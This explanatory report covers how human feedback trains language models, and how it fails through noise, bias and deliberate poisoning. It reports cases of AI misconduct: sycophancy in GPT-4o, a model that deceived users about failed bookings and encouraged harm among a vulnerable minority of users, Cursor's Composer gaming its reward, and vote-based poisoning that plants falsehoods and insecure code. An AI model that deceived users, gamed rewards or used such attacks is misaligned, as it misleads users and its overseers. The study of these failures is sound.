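# Auditing and Access Control for Human Feedback in Model Training

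## How human judgements become training data

In language model training, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's answers, such as a choice between two answers, a rating or a thumbs-up. Developers need it because a model that has only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text may continue a question instead of answering it. Some judgements come from annotators, whom a developer pays to judge or write answers and usually hires through a contracting firm. Others come from chatbot users or the developer's own staff. Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on these judgements to make it more likely to give the answers people preferred.

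The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being revised) divides the training that follows a model's initial training into three parts and places RLHF within one of them. The other two teach the model to imitate example answers and to solve tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Language models now supply many of the preference labels that people once gave. Academic studies find the machine-made labels about as good as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

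Feedback can go wrong at any step between the person who gives it and the model that learns from it, so it helps to know the steps in order.

### From a prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that set the pattern for turning human judgements into training data. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's online test page, and annotators wrote the rest. The team removed near-duplicates, stripped personal details from the training set and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. The annotators were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through the platform Upwork and the contracting firm Scale AI and chose using a screening test. They first wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language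 model at the time, to imitate those answers.

Next, the model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred one. One careless placement can therefore corrupt up to eight pairs. Because pairs from the same ranking are so similar, the model that Ouyang and colleagues were training on them overfit when they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt as a unit.

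The labels then go into a dataset, which at commercial scale involves contracts and deliveries. Lambert describes a fairly small purchase, worth around $500,000, in which the buyer and the contracting firm agree on detailed written instructions and the firm delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones, because the first weeks are used for calibration. Filtering is therefore routine, and whoever decides which batches to discard strongly influences what the model learns.

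From the surviving pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

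$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula's probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. When the rewards are equal, each response has a one-half probability of being chosen. As the gap grows, the probability for the response with the higher reward approaches one. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

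Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, none with human labels). The reward model, rather than a person, scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that without this penalty, the model could drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The reward model applies what it learned from the annotators, including any mistakes, to prompts that no annotator may have seen.

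A commercial system can use several reward signals at once. A reward signal is any score that reinforces answers during this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a GPT-4o update that turned out too flattering, lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company tries to capture. The relative weights of the signals shape the finished model, so a developer can greatly change the effect of human feedback without changing any labels.

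### DPO and KTO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with the drift penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so in the Bradley-Terry formula that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, that involves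 the language model alone:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the function on the right of the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to where the model started. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the label get the most weight. This is sensible when the label is right, but it gives a false label outsized influence when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

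Pairs are also expensive to collect. A chatbot user typically sees one answer and clicks thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points to Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) for such data, since it trains on single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The KTO loss compares how much more likely the model has become to give an answer with a baseline, roughly the model's average drift across all answers. The loss falls when an answer marked good rises above the baseline or one marked bad sinks below it.

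The effect levels off in both directions, so an example far from the baseline hardly changes the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this gives some protection against mislabelled data, because if the model has learned to avoid an answer marked as good, the mark may be wrong. They concede that the model may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though a single thumbs-up carries less information than a comparison.

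### What ten wrong labels do

Ouyang and colleagues note that the gap between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. If annotators compare answers A and B 100 times and 70 of the labels favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30) = 0.85. Flipping ten of those 70 labels reduces the gap to ln(60/40) = 0.41, so changing a tenth of all the labels removes more than half of A's advantage.

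Reinforcement learning can magnify this. In the ideal solution above, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap/β). With an illustrative β of 0.1, the factor is about 4,800 for the clean labels and 58 for the altered ones. If the starting model gives B a hundred times as often as A, ideal training on the clean labels makes it give A about 48 times as often as B. After ideal training on the altered labels, it still gives B more often, although 60 of the 100 labels favour A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained with DPO can still favour the minority's preferred answer if it leaned strongly enough towards that answer at the start. But a KTO update, at its default settings, moves the model towards the majority's choice. Real training runs do not reach the ideal solution, and a reward model that learns from thousands of prompts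 fits no single pair exactly, so the figures show the direction of the effect but exaggerate its size.

### Noise, bias and poisoning

All ten errors in the example counted against A. Suppose instead that annotators misclick at random one time in ten. On average, seven of the 70 votes for A are then recorded for B, and three of the 30 votes for B are recorded for A. Ten labels are still wrong, but the tally is 66 to 34 and the gap is 0.66. Errors with no consistent direction are called label noise, and averaging over many people does help against them. With thousands of comparisons, A's share settles close to 66%, and A stays ahead. A developer who knows the error rate can also calculate the true share: (0.66 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.70.

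Human preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 125,334 of the 321,600 labels (38.97%) in HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, are noisy. This estimate is not a count of mistakes, since a label that looks like an error may record a minority taste. Disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to the same paper, and some questions have no correct preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long.

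Biased feedback is honest feedback that consistently favours something the developer did not intend to reward. Annotators may prefer longer answers, or a fluent wrong answer over a hesitant right one. They may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Lambert observes that biases like sycophancy come from people themselves, and that developers often would not think to cover them in the instructions.

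Adding annotators does not correct a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose preferences have shifted by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ, however many labels the developer buys. For example, if a fifth of the labels carry a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap grows from zero to 0.12. This gap is tiny for one pair, but it recurs in the same direction across a whole class of prompts.

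Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent information a workforce supplies. If the judgements of teammates have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators in teams of 200 supply about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress and distress among annotators could have this effect. Nobody has directly measured that correlation among people who label preferences, and the paper presents no evidence that such strain has affected any particular model. However, the formula for the shift applies to shared bias from any cause.

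Poisoned feedback is feedback that somebody gives deliberately to change what the model learns. A lone attacker achieves little on a common prompt with many honest votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) lists this dilution among the reasons why training on user feedback has been considered safe, then breaks the assumption in experiments. An attacker does not spread false votes evenly. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) contrasts random corruption with an attacker who selects which comparisons to corrupt. If the attacker picks a subject that no honest person asks about, or puts an odd word into every prompt, all the votes on those prompts are the attacker's. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that is poisoned, can then be very low for the whole dataset but 100% on the prompts the attacker targets.

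A flipped preference label could result from a misclick, a bias toward confident prose, or sabotage. All three look the same in a file of labels, so telling them apart requires information about who gave the label and in what circumstances.

### Who can alter what

Which faults a person can introduce depends on their place in the pipeline. Users choose their prompts and votes but, as Hilel and colleagues stress, cannot write the answers they vote on. Annotators sometimes have more control. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that in Anthropic's dataset a single annotator both wrote the prompt and judged the two answers. Contracting firms organise the workforce and hold the labels until delivery.

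| Who | Can alter | Normally cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their prompts; their votes on the answers they receive | The text of the answers, except by way of the prompt; other people's votes |
| Annotators | Labels and rankings; sometimes prompts and example answers | Filters, reward weights and the labels of colleagues |
| Contracting firms | Who does the work and on which tasks; the data while the firm stores it | The developer's reward model, reward weights and training code |
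| Developers | Instructions, filters, reward weights and code; the dataset after delivery | What a user or annotator honestly thinks of an answer |

Each user or annotator contributes only a small part of the data, while one engineer with permission to edit the reward weights can change the effect of every label at once. Labelling instructions can affect the data just as broadly. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed the instructions correctly could therefore have labelled the same pair of responses in opposite ways at the two stages.

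### Records, access limits and audits

A provenance record states who gave a piece of feedback, when, on which model's answer, under which instructions, and what happened to it afterwards. Such records do not reveal on their own that a label is wrong, but once someone has found a bad label, they make it possible to find the other labels from the same account, team or week. They also help distinguish kinds of error. Random slips scatter across people and dates. A bias that comes from working conditions should appear as a shift that many annotators make together, perhaps just after a change of instructions, and poisoned labels may cluster in a few accounts. The datasets open to outside researchers seldom allow this analysis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that these datasets usually hold the prompts, answers and labels, and often the times, but that annotator identities are unreliable and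 logs of who worked on which tasks are often missing.

Access control limits who may submit, read, change or approve feedback data and the code and weights that use it. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per user limited how far any one customer could shape the InstructGPT data. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another judge the answers, so that an attacker would need an accomplice or luck. Measures like these work against poisoning and against tampering by outsiders. They do not reduce noise or bias, because the people responsible have authorised access, and an authorised annotator can still submit dishonest judgements within the limits.

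An audit checks feedback, the people who gave it, or the reward signal built from it against an independent standard. In the simplest audit, the developer mixes gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, into the ordinary tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels drift over time. Gold questions catch carelessness and random clicking fairly well. Bias is harder to catch because the standard must not share it. If all the annotators reward a confident tone, they will agree with one another, and a check on agreement won't detect the bias. The textbook therefore prescribes fact-checking and expert labels for answers that are fluent but wrong.

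Ouyang and colleagues had a second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, compare InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original 40 annotators had, which is fair evidence that the model had not merely learned those annotators' quirks. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the comparison would not have revealed a preference common to that workforce.

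An audit that samples prompts at random from a large dataset can miss poisoned feedback, because the sample may include none of the few prompts an attacker chose. Auditors have to check the accounts and prompts where something odd has happened, and they cannot find these without a provenance record.

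## User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people too heavily. Although nobody had tampered with the training data, the problem arose partly because honest feedback from ordinary users tended to favour answers that agreed with them.

### The update and its withdrawal

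OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to soften the behaviour. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

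About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure. In that post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May described the training. The update had combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal that drew on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

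The longer post gives OpenAI's "early assessment" of the causes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User votes can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives the weights of the signals or explains what the primary one measures, so outsiders cannot work out how much the user votes contributed.

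### How votes can outweigh another signal

An invented example makes the mechanism easier to see. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4. A second signal, which predicts user votes, scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If votes carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the combined rewards are

$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.6 - 0.1w$$

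$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.4(1-w) + 0.8w = 0.4 + 0.4w$$

The two answers score equally at $w = 0.4$. With the same user votes, the candid answer wins by 0.57 to 0.52 when votes have 30% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.55 when they have 50%.

Flattery becomes more common well before that point. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often, and training reaches the ideal solution from the previous section with β at 0.1. With no weight on votes, the trained model gives the flattering answer about 12% of the time. With a 30% weight on votes, it does so 38% of the time, even though the candid answer still has the higher reward.

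User votes can also decide the outcome without gaining weight. Suppose the primary signal has 70% of the weight and votes have 30%. Engineers then add a third signal that rewards something unrelated, such as up-to-date facts, and scores both answers the same. If its 30% weight comes entirely from the primary signal, the primary signal's preference for candour contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the voters' preference for flattery contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the flattering answer wins. Testing the third signal alone would reveal no problem, which fits OpenAI's suspicion that several harmless-looking changes did the damage together.

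Meta has published the reward weights from a comparable experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers from the chatbot Meta AI would get a heart reaction from users. The researchers then trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts.

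In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the model that gave hearts a middle weight received 9.7% more of them than the model trained without hearts, and the model with the highest weight received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the highest weight. Staff who read the answers noticed a more positive, bubbly tone. When training gave hearts too much weight, the model began ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues regard the middle weight as a healthy balance.

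The group of users voting may also be small. In their data, about one message in a thousand received a heart, and the hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly goodbye. People rarely reward a refusal, so the reward model gave lower scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data for this problem barely helped. The team left most of the data as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, much as OpenAI had been relying on its primary signal. Both approaches work only while the compensating signal keeps enough weight.

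### Why the checks missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

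The automated tests and the A/B test both looked good. But the company judged its A/B tests by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had been trained partly on thumbs. A model trained on users' votes should do well in a test that counts votes, even if it has become less honest. For example, anyone choosing among Meta's three versions by hearts alone would have released the one that had lost the most helpfulness. Across ten earlier model versions, the average score from Han and colleagues' reward model correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. They recommend using the score to decide on releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

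Some of the experts told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of that impression. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Employees gave the New York Times a more critical account, which Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reprints. Users in the tests preferred a candidate called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, management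 approved the release to prioritise engagement. OpenAI maintains in its post that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The remedy depends on whether anyone had identified the fault before launch. If nobody had, the missing control was a sycophancy evaluation. If the responsible team had identified it but was overruled, OpenAI also needed a rule that let such a finding stop a launch. Limits on access would have done little in either case, because users voted through the normal buttons and authorised staff chose the reward signals. Provenance records could have helped explain the votes afterwards, for instance by showing which subjects they came from.

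### Whether people rate agreement more highly

Experiments since the incident support OpenAI's remark that votes can favour agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, so a thumbs-up would have rewarded advice that made the conflict harder to repair.

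Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, because readers tended to take replies meant to be neutral as approval. Their results therefore cannot show whether people want more flattery or just dislike criticism. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made a finer comparison by giving one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. One put accuracy first, one called for mild sycophancy, one called for strong sycophancy, and one left the model's normal behaviour unchanged. Two hundred people discussed policy questions such as the four-day week, each with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Its satisfaction rating was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions.

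But the study did not detect any advantage for the two sycophantic versions over the normal one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly reports that ratings were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell once replies became openly sycophantic. People seem to penalize disagreement more reliably than they reward flattery. Naveed and Fain caution that their accuracy-first instructions may have changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so the low ratings could partly be a response to its tone.

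If people dislike gushing, it is odd that training on their votes would help produce it. One possible explanation is that the predicted vote keeps rising as answers get warmer, even beyond the range of warmth that users had rated. Another is that praise may earn a thumbs-up at first but annoy users after several days. OpenAI's first post admitted that the company had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. There is no direct evidence from the April update for either explanation.

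### Training on votes alone

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, used simulated users to test how far votes could push a model when no other reward restrained them. The team began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and judged the answers as those users would. The team trained the model on the resulting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with KTO, the method for single answers marked good or bad. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until user satisfaction stopped rising. The conversations came from about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

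| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | Avoiding the news that a booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
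| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In these first runs, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Background descriptions presented one group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the other as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this vulnerable group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This still happened when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

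The result resembles a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present, except that no attacker chose the cue. A user can also plant something deliberately through votes, as the next case shows. Auditors can easily miss this kind of behaviour because it barely changes an average over all users. If a model mistreats every member of a 2% group and no one else, the overall rate of bad answers rises by only two percentage points. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

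Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by mixing standard safety data into each round of training, in some runs up to three-quarters of the total. The harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely declined, but the model did better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the added data mostly made the problem harder to detect.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a variant that turned the vetoed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the veto caught most of the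 openly harmful conversations, but the model learned the behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

The simulated users are the study's main weakness. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup for risky choices is unrealistic, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. They reply that a small share is enough to produce the behaviour. They also found similar behaviour in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that training on user votes can produce this behaviour, but weak evidence of how often it does so in products, where other reward signals are usually present. To detect the behaviour, they suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, which only the developer can do. A developer with provenance records could also check whether the model treats any group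 of users differently.

### Signals from programmers

Developers can learn from users who never click a thumb. The company behind Cursor, an editor for writing code with AI, trains its models on what programmers do with the models' suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the system for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, its expected reward is

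$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by speaking up only when it expects acceptance at least a quarter of the time. Cursor releases a new version, collects the reactions and has the data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same for a given amount of use. The gain came almost entirely from sparing programmers suggestions they would have rejected.

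Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, has a harder job, and programmers' reactions to it are also harder to turn into a score. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor runs automated tests on each new version before releasing it.

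Cursor also admits that Composer twice learned to game the reward. Composer can call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor saw during monitoring that the rate of editing was falling steeply, and changed the reward.

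Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people with work to finish will notice when the model isn't helping. That is plausible for code, which often fails soon after a bad edit, but less reassuring for personal advice, where the person being flattered may be the least likely to object. Fast retraining adds another risk. OpenAI took two days to recognise what was wrong with its April update, and a five-hour cycle could produce nine new versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before.

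### What OpenAI changed, and the evidence since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. In some cases, users would be able to volunteer for an early test phase, and the company would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already promised in its first post to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Developers can also pay contractors to rate answers for sycophancy, but then someone has to check the contractors' work.

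GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, did much better on the company's own measures. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a score of 14.5 for the prevalence of sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model 5.2 and its reasoning version 4. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports preliminary live measurements in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The live figures suggest that the improvement went beyond a fixed set of test questions. They don't show whether the new launch rule works, because a model that passes its evaluations doesn't require the company to refuse a popular release.

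OpenAI later extended its testing to emotional reliance, which in May it had described as a research topic outside the launch process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, lists emotional reliance among several new evaluations. It also reports that an update made after work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%, again by the company's own measurement.

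OpenAI still had a commercial incentive to make its models warmer after April. The data-labelling company Surge AI recounts that when GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT, some users complained that it was stiff and robotic. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities in October. Warmth is not the same as sycophancy, but developers receive complaints like these through the same channels as the user ratings that contributed to the flattering April update.

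Naveed and Fain's independent tests of a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, still found considerable sycophancy. With no special instructions, the model sided with the user's stated view in 72 to 80% of cases on three sets of two-choice questions, where an impartial model would average about 50%. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to factual questions, the model ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, which rose to 81.9% when it was instructed to put accuracy first. Naveed and Fain tested a small model outside ChatGPT and did not run GPT-4o for comparison, so their figures describe how much sycophancy remains but not how much OpenAI has removed.

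## False facts planted through votes by a single user

Hilel and colleagues investigated what one dishonest user could do with the same feedback buttons that GPT-4o's users had. GPT-4o had become too flattering without the need for dishonest votes. The team published its first results in July 2025 and a revised version for ICLR 2026. The attacker could write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but could not touch the training data or the code. With a few hundred votes, the attacker got a small language model to prefer false statements to true ones and to write insecure code, even in reply to people who had never used the attacker's prompts. The effect was much weaker when the model had to state a planted fact in its own words. The team did not test a commercial product.

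### How votes can teach a falsehood

An attacker can plant a false fact even though users can vote only on answers the model has produced. The attacker writes a prompt that supplies a true statement and a false one and asks the model to pick one at random. When the model picks the false statement, the attacker clicks thumbs-up. A thumbs-down on the true statement also helps. When the developer next trains on user feedback, the model becomes more likely to give the false statement, and some of this change carries over to questions without the attacker's instructions.

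An effective prompt has to resemble the question other people will ask, so that training on the prompt also changes the model's answer to that question. The model has to give the false answer sometimes, or the attacker will have nothing to vote for. But if the model already gives that answer every time, voting for it won't teach the model anything new.

A simplified calculation shows why an even split suits the attacker. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$, the attacker sees it in a share $p$ of attempts. Each thumbs-up then pushes the model towards that answer with a strength proportional to $1-p$, so the average push per prompt is proportional to

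$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$ it is about 25 times smaller, so an attacker who waited for a rare mistake would need far more prompts.

Asking a model to choose at random was enough to get close to an even split. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, did so 47% and 68% of the time. Hilel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so its result shows only that a large commercial model will produce the answers an attacker needs.

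### What the experiments found

Most experiments trained Zephyr with KTO. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users' votes.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to teach the model that an invented word was the name of a real African animal. The researchers then showed the model two statements, only one of which treated the animal as real, and asked which was correct. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that other users would ask. For comparison, the researchers used direct access to the training data to pair the plain question with the false answer, which raised the figure to 97%.

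They repeated the attack with false financial news and with code that disables the check on a website's security certificate. The revised version also reports a run with DPO. The table gives the results with 2,000 examples and 10% poisoning.

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | Training method | Bad option chosen from two | Bad content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Training data | KTO | 97% | 93% |
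| Invented animal | Prompts and votes | KTO | 51–65% | No effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | KTO | 80.7% | No effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and votes | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The financial news figure overstates the attack's effect, because the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack. The paper attributes this earlier rate to small models' tendency to guess when a financial question is ambiguous.

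The open-ended answers are a better guide to what a user would experience. GPT-4o judged whether these answers contained the planted material, and it agreed with the researchers in every case they checked. In runs with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10 to 40% of them poisoned, the planted facts about animals and news never appeared in the answers. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. With direct access, the attacker had reached 93% using 200 poisoned examples, so allowing only prompts and votes protected the model considerably.

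Insecure code was easier to plant. Hilel and colleagues suggest that overwriting what a model has learned is harder than making an existing behaviour more common. Zephyr could already write code without the certificate check, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. A programmer could easily miss the omission because the code still works.

The paper describes the DPO results as comparable to those for KTO, but 11% is far below 51%. This holds whether 11% is the total or the increase over the original model, which the paper leaves unclear. The run does show that the attack can have some effect without KTO. It used only one poisoning rate and dataset size, so it doesn't show how much more an attacker might achieve against DPO.

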